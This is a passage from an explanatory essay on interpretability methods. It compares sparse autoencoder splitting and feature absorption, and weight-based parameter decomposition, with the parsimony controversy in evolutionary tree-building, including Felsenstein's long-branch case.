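Description length also gives a rule for splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average, so maximizing sparsity always selects it. If A and B are independent, the three-latent version takes 0.95 bits per input and the two-latent version takes 0.94, so minimizing description length selects two latents. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the three-latent version takes only 0.69 bits and is selected instead. For a realist this is progress, because the number of latents now depends on how the features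 occur.

But those figures assume that the sender encodes each latent separately. A sender who encodes them jointly can use the fact that "A only" and "both" are never on together. With the best joint code, the two dictionaries give descriptions of exactly the same length, so neither is preferred. Ayonrinde and colleagues favor separate codes because people need to understand latents one at a time. That is a good reason, but it concerns the people reading the description, not the network. They also show that a code that includes "bird" only when "animal" is on gives a shorter description than separate latents for birds and other animals. A sparsity penalty would never favor this hierarchy. The researcher still has to choose how much reconstruction error to tolerate.

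A theorem from the 1960s seems to limit this dependence on language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s in a programming language L, written K_L(s), is the length of the shortest program in L that prints s. The invariance theorem concerns universal languages, which can express any computable procedure. For any two of them there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

|K_L₁(s) − K_L₂(s)| ≤ c

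The proof is to put an interpreter for L₂, written in L₁, in front of any L₂ program. The result is an L₁ program that prints the same string and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* stresses that the constant does not depend on s. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that a text like *War and Peace* would have a nearly definite complexity.

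A constant of a few hundred bits is negligible in a description of a novel, but it can exceed the difference in length between two explanations of a small mechanism. Suppose c is 300 and one explanation is 40 bits shorter than its rival in L₁. The theorem allows the rival to be up to 560 bits shorter in L₂. Rival decompositions of one layer may be this close. If a short program can turn "blue square" into "blue" and "square", and another can turn them back, then the shortest descriptions of the two sets of latents differ in length by no more than the length of those programs. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the constant a "fundamental problem" for short sequences, and notes that for any sequence there is some machine on which it is as simple as possible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends using only "natural" machines, which have no extreme biases built in, but concedes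 that the choice remains partly subjective.

The theorem helps even less with the bit counts researchers use in practice. It is about shortest programs, which no algorithm can find in general, while the figures for GPT-2 come from a fixed coding scheme. If two such schemes differ by a tenth of a bit per token, the gap between their totals grows with every token, so no constant bounds it.

### Whether there is a right resolution

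Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. A conventionalist would expect this, since on that view nothing in the network determines the right size. The realist replies that we choose how finely a dictionary describes the network, but the structure it describes exists regardless, just as a coast exists whatever the scale of the map.

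Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state the realist reply mathematically. They assume that a model's activations are exact sums of "atoms" from a large fixed set, with at most K present at once. They also assume that every combination of K atoms occurs, in freely varying strengths, and that no small group of directions is close to redundant. Under these conditions, no other dictionary describes the activations exactly with fewer active latents. Any dictionary with fewer entries must use at least twice as many active latents on some inputs.

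In the coloured-shapes example, a single "blue square" direction reproduces the sum of blue and square perfectly if each is only ever on or off. But if each can be strong while the other is weak, no single direction can reproduce all the mixtures, so the network's activations rule out the nine-latent dictionary.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom should still recover the most common ones if the sparsity setting is right. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't encourage sparsity, the median overlap was 1%.

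They also found that some split latents came back together. A small dictionary had a latent for words beginning with "a". At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had largely replaced it, each mixing the general direction with a specific one. At 131,072, the general latent returned alongside the specific ones. The splitting disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so it may have come from too tight a limit on the number of active latents.

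These results fit better with Paulo and Belrose's than they first appear to. Peng and colleagues asked whether a small dictionary's latents survive in larger ones, while Paulo and Belrose asked how much of a large dictionary recurs. Both findings would follow if common latents were stable and rare ones were not, and in both studies the latents that fired most often were the most likely to recur. I think the realist has the stronger argument about the common latents, because if resolution were only a matter of choice, we would have no reason to expect the same directions to persist across dictionary sizes and bodies of text.

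However, the guarantee depends on the sparsity setting K, which nobody knows in advance. All of these dictionaries are also built to favor sparsity, which could explain some of their agreement.

The map comparison also fits some of the evidence badly, because a finer map should not leave out places that a coarser one covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. The average activation rate fell as dictionaries grew, up to a million latents. One known cause is absorption, in which a general latent stays off because a more specific one is on. Human judges could not distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent from the originals, so poor imitations do not explain most of the failures.

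Larger dictionaries can also contain near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units". Latents and concepts should match one to one, with no concept left out, no latent unused, and few latents active at once. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs against these criteria. The latents that accounted for the largest share of activation were slightly harder to interpret than the rest and more often had near-copies. In one dictionary, a latent for "the" and another for words such as "whose" rarely fired together, but their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations had much the same effect on its output. Counting them as two concepts would mean counting by what triggers them, since their effects are nearly the same.

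Zhang and Wang's test of whether a latent has a single meaning applies to a set of concepts "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity". Their criteria do not specify how fine the concepts should be, so the researcher has to state it. If Peng and colleagues are right, the atoms would supply that granularity. Peng and colleagues have so far tested their theory only on embedding models, and name the residual streams of language models as a natural next step.

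Differences between seeds are harder for the realist to explain, because two runs with the same size and sparsity have the same resolution. The realist can say that the region the latents span is real if it stays the same when the latents vary. That fits Gerasimov and colleagues' results, but the realist must then give up the claim that each latent in the region is a part of the network.

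## When the simplest answer is wrong

Two runs of a sparse autoencoder could agree on every latent and both be wrong, if the network doesn't use the sparsest description of its activations. More data would not help, because the fault would lie in the rule of choosing the sparsest description. Systematists have had a proven example of such a failure since 1978. It concerns parsimony and is fairly easy to follow because parsimony works by counting.

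### Counting changes on a tree

Parsimony scores an evolutionary tree by the smallest number of trait changes that could have produced the traits we see. We can compare four species, A, B, C and D, on a trait with two states, 0 and 1. If we ignore where the common ancestor sits, the three possible trees are AB|CD, AC|BD and AD|BC. In AB|CD, a middle branch separates A and B from C and D.

Suppose A and B have state 1, while C and D have state 0. On AB|CD, one change on the middle branch accounts for this. On either of the other trees the character must have changed twice, for instance once on the branch to A and once on the branch to B. Most characters don't discriminate between the trees at all. If all four species agree, no tree needs a change, and if one species differs from the rest, every tree needs exactly one, on that species' own branch. Only characters that split the species two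 against two affect the choice:

| Which species match | Changes if A is joined to B | Changes if A is joined to C | Changes if A is joined to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A with C, B with D | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A with D, B with C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If six of ten such characters are of the first kind, three of the second and one of the third, AB|CD needs 14 changes, AC|BD needs 17 and AD|BC needs 19. Parsimony therefore selects AB|CD, and accepting that tree means treating the four characters that conflict with it as homoplasy. With four species, parsimony always selects the tree that the most two-against-two characters support.

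### Why prefer fewer changes?

Hennig's answer was to presume that a shared derived trait is homologous unless there is evidence against it. If biologists had to prove homology for every trait before using it, he wrote, their subject would "lose all the ground on which it stands". Brower quotes the passage in *Systematics and Parsimony*, a defence of the method by an editor of the journal *Cladistics*.

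James Farris developed the rule into an argument about evidence in *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis* (1983). He argued that a tree explains a shared trait only if the species could have inherited it from a common ancestor on that tree. When a trait conflicts with the tree, anyone who wants to keep the tree must dismiss the trait as homoplasy, a likeness that arose independently. If nothing apart from the tree suggests that it did, the dismissal is an ad hoc hypothesis, which serves only to get rid of contrary evidence. People who used such hypotheses freely could keep any theory they liked, so Farris concluded that systematists should choose the tree that needs the fewest.

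Critics said a method that minimises homoplasy must assume that homoplasy is rare. Farris compared parsimony with fitting a straight line to scattered points. The standard method picks the line that minimises the total squared distance to the points, but nobody thinks this method assumes the points lie close to the line.

Farris also gave an example with three species, in which ten characters unite A with B and one unites B with C. Grouping A with B requires the one conflicting character to be homoplasy. The other ten can be homologies or homoplasies, since A and B could be close relatives even if they had acquired all ten traits separately. If homoplasy is so common that only one of the eleven characters is a true homology, and each is equally likely to be that one, there is a 10 in 11 chance that it unites A with B. If all eleven are homoplasies, the data don't favor either grouping. He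 concluded that abundant homoplasy can weaken the preference for the most parsimonious tree but can never reverse it.

The argument depends on the words "equally well". Homoplasy could be just as abundant but concentrated in the traits that A and B share, for example because both lineages evolved fast. Then all ten characters could easily be misleading and the eleventh reliable.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objected on more general grounds. Farris had cited Sober's early work on simplicity in support of parsimony, but in *Reconstructing the Past* (1988) Sober argued that an observation favours one hypothesis over another only given assumptions about how the observation came about. On this view, a tree with fewer changes is better supported only if evolution works in a way that makes it so, and a general principle of simplicity cannot replace knowledge of that process. Velasco gives the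 example that the number of limbs is a better guide to kinship than the number of teeth, which is a better guide than the number of hairs. Counting every change equally is therefore a weighting too, and it needs as much justification as any other. Farris accepted unequal weights in principle, but a biologist has to know something about how traits evolve to set them.

### Felsenstein's four species

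Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, specified an evolutionary process and asked which tree parsimony would select given unlimited data from it. In the true tree, AB|CD, a character changes state with probability p on the branches to A and C, and with probability q on the other three branches (to B, to D and in the middle). Changes from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 are equally probable, and the characters evolve independently.

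A two-against-two character can match A with B, which supports the true tree, or A with C, which supports a false one. Summing the probabilities of all the ways each pattern can arise gives

P(A matches B) − P(A matches C) = (1 − 2q)(q(1 − q) − p²)

where each P is the probability of that two-against-two pattern. Felsenstein assumes that q is less than one half, so the sign depends on the second bracket. If p² is greater than q(1 − q), the misleading pattern is the more common.

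With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, p² is 0.16 and q(1 − q) is 0.09. The pattern that supports the true tree has probability 0.068, the pattern that wrongly joins A to C has probability 0.124, and the pattern that joins A to D has probability 0.052. In a small sample, parsimony may select the true tree by luck. With a hundred characters, it ranks AC|BD above the true tree about 88% of the time, and with a thousand it practically always does. A method that converges on a wrong answer as the data grow is called statistically inconsistent.

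When q is small, the condition is roughly that p² exceeds q. Two coincidental changes, one on each long branch, are then more probable than a single change on the short middle branch. This can happen even when change is uncommon. If q is 0.01, a p of 0.1 is enough. But the branches must be unequal, since parsimony gets this tree right when p equals q. Haber notes in *On Probability and Systematics* that biologists call the error long-branch attraction and the range of trees where it occurs the Felsenstein zone.

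Farris replied that the model describes nothing real. No organism has indefinitely many characters, systematists do not sample them at random, and a morphologist who looked closely would often discover that two similar traits had separate origins. He wrote that the case proves at most that parsimony presumes Felsenstein's models are unrealistic, which everyone agrees they are. He compared the worry with Descartes's demon, who might be deceiving us about everything.

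The comparison is unfair, because unequal rates of evolution are an ordinary biological possibility. Farris himself thought horseshoe crabs had probably evolved more slowly than insects. His reply is also a partial concession. If parsimony fails under certain conditions, a biologist who relies on it is relying on a belief about the evolutionary process, as Sober said.

### Likelihood, and the dispute of 2016

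Felsenstein's alternative was maximum likelihood. The biologist writes down a model of how characters change, works out how probable the observed data would be on each tree, and adjusts quantities such as p and q to make that probability as high as possible. If n_i characters show pattern i, and the model gives that pattern probability P_i, then

likelihood = P₁^n₁ × P₂^n₂ × P₃^n₃ × …

The likelihood method selects the tree with the highest likelihood, calculated from every pattern, including those that parsimony ignores. In the four-species case, A alone differs from the others in about 18% of characters, and B alone in about 6%, which suggests that the branch to A is long. The data suggest the same about the branch to C. Two long branches are likely to produce coincidental matches, so characters that match A with C are weaker evidence of kinship under likelihood than under parsimony.

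Likelihood converges on the true tree if the model is right. Felsenstein admitted that systematists would hardly ever have a model they could believe, and that parsimony might still do well across many models when parallel changes are rare. But he thought the method should be considered "guilty until proven innocent".

In 1997 the mathematicians Christopher Tuffley and Mike Steel proved that parsimony is also a likelihood method under a model in which every character has its own probability of change on every branch, and changes in one character carry no information about changes in another. Under this model, the most parsimonious tree is always a maximum likelihood tree. This weakens the claim that parsimony has no statistical basis, but it does not help in Felsenstein's case. With four species, each new character adds five unknown probabilities, so the number of unknowns grows along with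 the data, and maximum likelihood is no longer guaranteed to converge on the true tree. Felsenstein had already identified the same problem in an earlier likelihood method of Farris's, which estimated the traits of ancestors along with the tree.

The argument continued after likelihood and related statistical methods became standard. In January 2016 the editors of *Cladistics*, the journal of the Willi Hennig Society, wrote that its "epistemological paradigm" was parsimony and that a parsimony tree was enough unless there was a pertinent reason to add trees from other methods. Critics on Twitter called this dogma and religion under the hashtag #parsimonygate.

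Brower replies that any method can be inconsistent when its model does not fit, and that with real species nobody can check whether a method is converging on the truth. He also cites his 2011 survey with Eirik Rindal, which covered papers that had analysed the same data both by parsimony and with a model. In more than 99% of cases, the authors had found no difference worth mentioning. This is some evidence that published data rarely fall in the Felsenstein zone, but the test is coarse, since two trees can differ in ways an author doesn't mention, and methods that agree can share an error.

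Brower's other, more radical defence is that cladists prefer the most parsimonious tree because it needs the fewest ad hoc hypotheses, not because they think it more likely to be true. Pattern cladists take a similar view. Felsenstein's proof doesn't count against anyone who holds this view consistently. But if parsimony is all they have to go on, they have no grounds for saying that crocodiles and birds share a recent ancestor.

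### The same failure in a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose that among inputs that mention an animal, half mention a dog and half mention some other animal. Suppose also that the network represents "animal" by a unit vector a and "dog" by a perpendicular unit vector d. Its activations are then a for other animals and a + d for dogs.

| Input | Latents on in the true dictionary | Latents on in the rival dictionary |
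|---|---|---|
| Other animal | "animal" | "animal, unless it is a dog" |
| Dog | "animal" and "dog" | "dog", with direction a + d |
| Average number on | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the rival has a lower sparsity penalty. A larger sample would not change the two averages. The encoder can keep the "animal" latent off for dogs just by taking the dot product of the activation with a − d, because (a − d)·(a + d) = 1 − 1 = 0.

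Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption. They proved that training has a downhill path all the way to it. Let δ run from 0, for the true dictionary, to 1, for full absorption. If a fraction p₁₁ of inputs contain both features and p₁₀ contain only the general one, the reconstruction stays perfect throughout and the summed activations average

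p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

For the dogs this is 1.5 − 0.5δ, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof allows the "dog" latent's direction to be longer than 1, which many autoencoders do not. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the penalty still favours absorption when every direction must have length 1. With that constraint, the average sum of activations in the dog example falls to about 1.21, and the average number of active latents still falls to 1.0.

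Chanin and colleagues also trained a small autoencoder on synthetic data with four features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When they changed one thing, so that feature 1 appeared only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 1 came to include feature 0's direction, and the latent for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present. The other two latents were unaffected. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases.

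Chanin and colleagues tested a real model on spelling, where the right answer is known. One dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B has a latent that fires on words beginning with S, but on "short" a latent for that particular word fires instead. To find out whether this latent also represented the first letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best detects words beginning with S. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent would, so it adds a similar amount in that direction.

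They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated the latents. Removing the "short" latent hurt the answer far more than removing any other. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect. Some of the information the model uses to spell "short" was therefore in a latent that anyone would have labelled as a word.

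Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure covers only first letters and counts a case only when the general latent is completely off, so it probably undercounts absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption.

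These results limit what a researcher can infer from a dictionary. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that in an optimal dictionary no latent turns on only when another is on. A "dog" latent would do that if the dictionary also had a complete "animal" latent. The objective would therefore remove the complete "animal" latent even if the network had the general concept, so its absence is not evidence that the network lacks the concept. Dorrell also found that real sparse autoencoders satisfy the optimality conditions on the text they were trained on, but increasingly fail them as text becomes less similar to it. This means the latents are partly adapted to which features happen to occur together in the training sample.

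Some researchers use the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite error. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study cases where specific features disappear into a general one, as when apple, banana and pear collapse into "fruit". Suppose k specific features are present, each made of the shared direction plus its own part of size α. Coding them separately costs λk in sparsity penalty and leaves no error. Coding only the shared direction costs λ, but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

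λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With two fruits present and α = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.5. A researcher can stay below it by weakening the penalty. Weakening the penalty does not help in the dog example, because folding "animal" into "dog" adds no reconstruction error, so any positive penalty favours the folding.

### Setting the sparsity wrongly

The objective can favour a wrong dictionary even when features don't form a hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 orthogonal features whose appearances were correlated, with an average of 11 present at a time. Autoencoders that allowed 11 active latents recovered the features. With a limit of 5, every latent mixed several features. With a limit of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were still correct.

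With a limit of 5 active latents, the mixed dictionary reconstructed the data better than the correct one, so the mixing was not a failure of training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the correct dictionary by hand, applied the same limit and measured a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed dictionary. If a latent for one feature includes a little of whatever tends to accompany it, the autoencoder can partly reconstruct features it has no latents left to represent. The reverse happens with features that tend not to occur together, so a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter. In a smaller experiment, with an average of two features present and a limit of 1.8, they started training from the correct dictionary, and training moved away from that dictionary.

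This undermines the common practice of judging sparse autoencoders by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, because the correct dictionary would lose that comparison at any sparsity below the true level. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the level at which the latents' directions are, on average, closest to right angles. In their synthetic data, this method gives the true value of 11. In Gemma 2 2B, it gives a level at which single latents also do best at detecting known concepts. The researchers conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse. But the synthetic features were built to be at right angles, and nobody knows how close Gemma's features are to that.

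### Repairs

Changing the size or the sparsity setting does not remove absorption, so most proposed fixes change the objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains nested dictionaries. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Suppose "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "dog" is not. The smallest dictionary's squared error on each dog is 2 if "animal" stays off, because it misses both a and d, and 1 if "animal" comes on. Unlike the ordinary objective, the nested one therefore penalizes leaving "animal" off for dogs.

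On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, nesting reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The nested autoencoder explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary version, and took about 50% longer to train. We would expect worse reconstruction if absorption was helping the ordinary version use fewer active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not fix every problem, and *Tree SAE* (2026) tries instead to learn the hierarchy of features directly.

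Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For two latents with similar directions, it sums each latent's squared activations over the batch, takes the square root of each sum, and adds the two roots. Spreading one feature over two latents usually increases this total. Their guarantee depends on the general feature often appearing strongly without the specific one, a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked. It does not rule out partial absorption in the dog example, where half of the animals are dogs, because the sum of the two roots is lowest when the "dog" latent includes half of the "animal" direction. The full penalty counteracts this by weighting each pair by how similar its directions are, so pairs at right angles add nothing.

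Each repair adds an assumption about what features are like. Nesting assumes that general features should come first, and the batch penalty assumes that distinct features point in distinct directions. Likelihood methods in systematics likewise improved on parsimony by adding a model of evolution, and they are only as reliable as that model.

### Wrong about what?

Parsimony can be systematically wrong because the trees it infers are supposed to match an actual history. If trees were only convenient summaries of traits, AC|BD would be an excellent summary of Felsenstein's data. Similarly, a researcher who calls absorption an error, and means more than that it is inconvenient, assumes that the network has features the dictionary should have matched. A conventionalist can still object to absorption on practical grounds, because someone who used the "starts with S" latent to detect words that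 start with S would miss "short".

In the experiments on synthetic data, the researchers chose the features that generated the data, and that choice determines which dictionary is correct. If the same activations in the dog example came instead from two exclusive categories, "dog" in the direction a + d and "other animal" in the direction a, the rival dictionary would be correct and the one with 1.5 active latents would be wrong. In Felsenstein's case, by contrast, likelihood can distinguish the trees because no choice of branch probabilities on AC|BD would give the same frequencies for all the patterns that AB|CD produces.

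Activations from a real network may be more informative than this. If "animal" and "dog" vary in strength separately, as blue and square did in the coloured-shapes example, two latents are needed. But the penalty still distorts the result. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary a little, its latent became active again on combined inputs, but in a typical case its activation was only 0.22 when the feature's true strength was 1. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether any dictionary for a real model is uniquely correct.

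The ablation on "short" is the strongest evidence that absorption misdescribes a real network. The researchers chose the category "starts with S" and trained the probe to find a direction for it, but they did not choose how the model would use that direction. Later layers used it to spell "short" even though the dictionary's "starts with S" latent was off. An objective that rewards only sparse reconstruction of the activations does not measure how later layers use them.

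## Splitting the weights into parts that can be removed

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activations well and still give a wrong picture of how later layers use them, as happened with the latent for "short". Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into parts, and tests the split by removing some of the parts and checking the network's final output. Any selection of parts gives the same network with different weights, whereas an autoencoder adds a second network with its own design.

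### Rank-one pieces

Recent versions split one weight matrix at a time. They write the matrix W as a sum of "rank-one" matrices, each the product of two vectors, plus a leftover Δ that training keeps small:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ + Δ

A single piece does something simple to a list of activations x:

(UVᵀ)x = (V·x)U

Each piece measures how much of the direction V the input contains and outputs that amount along the direction U. The number of pieces, C, can be larger than the number of rows or columns in the layer's weight matrix.

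A weight matrix can be written as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of a projection onto the horizontal direction and a projection onto the vertical, but the projections onto any other pair of perpendicular directions also sum to it. A method for splitting the weights therefore needs additional criteria to choose among these sums.

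The first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, came out in early 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists its problems. Each component was as large as the whole network, so memory ran out quickly. The user had to specify in advance how many components an input needs, and the method found the known mechanisms of toy networks only for a narrow range of settings. It also used gradients to estimate which components mattered, but gradients are often poor predictors of the effect of removing a component. The stochastic version uses rank-one components and trains a helper network to predict, for each input, how far each component can be removed. During training, it removes the supposedly unneeded components by random amounts.

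This version recovered the mechanisms of harder toy networks. Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then tried it on GPT-2 small with just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces, and suppressing the directions of one or two of them made the model much less likely to predict the right sport. They also noticed that, with so little data, the method can write new computation into pieces that the two sentences don't use, if the new circuit is smaller than the network's own. They describe a related method from 2025, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which reconstructs gradients rather than weights.

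### Why "in any combination" matters

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first version to split a whole language model. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and each should be simple. As few pieces as possible should matter on any one input, and removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output on that input.

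To state the third demand exactly, let g be the importance that the helper network gives a piece on some input, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on. A piece with g = 0 can be on, off or anything in between, and the output should be about the same for every choice of r across all the pieces.

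Removing all the unimportant pieces at once and checking the output is not a sufficient test. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with an invented decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. For each input in the training data, it has a piece that gives the right output on that input when everything else is off and is labeled important only there. One last piece, labeled important nowhere, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition adds up correctly, needs only one piece on any given input and reproduces every output, but anyone could construct the pieces for the inputs without looking inside the network.

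Suppose a network has a single weight, 2, which doubles its input, and there are three inputs to explain. The lookup table has three pieces of weight 2 and a fourth of −4, so the total is still 2. On the first input, the first piece gives the right answer by itself. But the third demand allows any unimportant piece to be on as well. If the second piece is on, the weight is 4 and the output is twice what it should be, so the table fails. The accurate description, one piece of weight 2 that matters on every input, passes.

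The same requirement means VPD has to count both pieces as important when they cancel each other. If one pushes the output up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. The requirement also lets explanations of single inputs be combined. If one set of pieces accounts for the first input and another set for the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

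Nobody can test every combination, so VPD samples some at random and uses an adversary to find others, adjusting the values of r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out the adversary, a later search could find removals from the resulting decompositions that made the output worse than random.

The demand for simplicity rules out treating the entire network as one component. Restricting pieces to rank one helps, but some pieces still did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along V and the other when it pointed the opposite way. VPD therefore adds a penalty of s log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of tokens on which a piece matters. Because the penalty grows slightly faster than s, splitting such a piece can reduce the total. A piece that matters on 500 tokens adds about 4,484, while two pieces that matter on 250 each add about 3,986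 together. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely because it worked, and say they are not confident it is the best one.

### Results on a small language model

Their test model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they split. They allowed for up to 38,912 pieces. The method used 9,972, of which 205 were needed for the average token. With every piece on, the model predicts text almost as well as the original (a loss of 2.72 against 2.71). With only the important pieces on, the loss rises to 2.94, which the original reached after about 12% of its training compute.

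A single piece often spans several components of the architecture. In the second attention layer, the query and key pieces, which determine where a token attends, are each spread across more than one attention head. Removing one query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and the evidence suggests that it does so through several heads at once. An analysis that treated each head as a unit would have split this behaviour among them.

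The choice of removals can greatly affect a finding. For example, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second attention layer's output pieces at the last token, the probability fell to 0.015, so the layer clearly matters. They also removed the same pieces from a circuit they had pruned from the decomposition for this prediction. The probability fell to 0.021 when the adversary chose what was on outside the circuit, but stayed at about 1 when everything outside the circuit was off. A researcher who used only the second, simpler test would have concluded that the layer does nothing here. Pruning with that test also produced a circuit of only 14 pieces, which failed completely against the adversary.

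VPD did poorly in an independent test on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For VPD's pieces, the judge was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, but only 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen3 8B, where guessing would give 20%. For pieces from the authors' own method, it was right 57% to 68% of the time. Researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own, and VPD needs a lot of tuning, but its good results on a four-layer model may still not carry over to larger ones.

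Cao and colleagues think the weights alone allow too many decompositions, so they tie each piece to one latent of an activation dictionary, which they train at the same time. This may well make the pieces more readable, but it brings back a sparsity rule for activations and the risk of absorption.

### A stable number of different pieces

The size of a sparse dictionary strongly affects its latents. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD has the same weakness by running it with half to four times its usual capacity. Each run kept between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces in use. (The figure of 9,972 comes from a looser definition of "in use.") In the transcoders they used for comparison, which are wide, sparse networks trained to compute an MLP's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

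The third demand should produce this result. If VPD replaced two general pieces with many narrow ones, each suited to a few inputs, the narrow pieces would fail for the same reason as the lookup table.

They also matched parts between small and large runs, counting two parts as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the latents in a per-layer transcoder, which has a separate dictionary for each MLP, 57.0% had more than one match in a dictionary eight times larger. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% when capacity rose from half to four times the usual amount. This is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because a part with no match also counts as having no more than one, and VPD's parts match poorly between runs even when only the random seed changes. The steady count is better evidence.

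For the comparison between seeds, Bushnaq and colleagues took each part from one run, found the most similar part in another, and averaged the similarities:

| Parts compared | Training target | Average best match | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, write directions (U) | Model's output | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, read directions (V) | Model's output | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | Model's output | 0.28 | 0.01 |
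| Per-layer transcoder | Model's output | 0.44 | not given |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Model's output | 0.35 | not given |
| Per-layer transcoder | Activations at each layer | 0.81 | not given |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Activations at each layer | 0.61 | not given |

(A cross-layer transcoder's latents can write to several layers.) The figure for whole pieces is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the product of the similarities of their U and V vectors, so a pair that matches at 0.7 on each matches at only 0.49 overall. All three VPD figures are far above the untrained ones, so the runs find something in common, but a typical piece from one run has no close counterpart in another.

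The number of pieces can therefore stay the same while the pieces change. The two-by-two identity matrix, for example, always takes two rank-one pieces, but if both are needed on every input, nothing determines which two perpendicular directions they use. One run might use the horizontal and vertical and another the diagonals, and their pieces would match at only 0.5. If some inputs were purely horizontal and the others purely vertical, the method would use the horizontal and vertical pieces, because each input would then need one piece instead of two.

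Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, give this as one of several reasons why runs differ, and say that in such cases only the sum of the pieces is meaningful. The read and write directions of cooperating matrices can also drift together without affecting the output, and some runs may not have finished converging. A realist could accept the first explanation and say that the real part is the whole block, as with the unstable latents that cover the same plane. But when Bushnaq and colleagues grouped pieces that tend to matter together, the average match was still only 0.32. They did not tune the grouping carefully, so a better one might support the realist more.

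The steady number of parts also depends on the penalties, which were the same in every run. Bushnaq and colleagues report that when the penalty on frequently used parts is too weak, the decomposition has fewer parts, each with more unrelated functions. So the simplicity criterion partly determines the number of parts, though capacity does not.

The pieces found also depend on the choice of data. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same four-layer model for only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and put everything those prompts don't use in the leftover Δ. Runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially on the read directions. This decomposition found 77 pieces, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. Pieces that always work together on the two prompts can merge into one, because the data include no other input that uses some of them without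 the rest.

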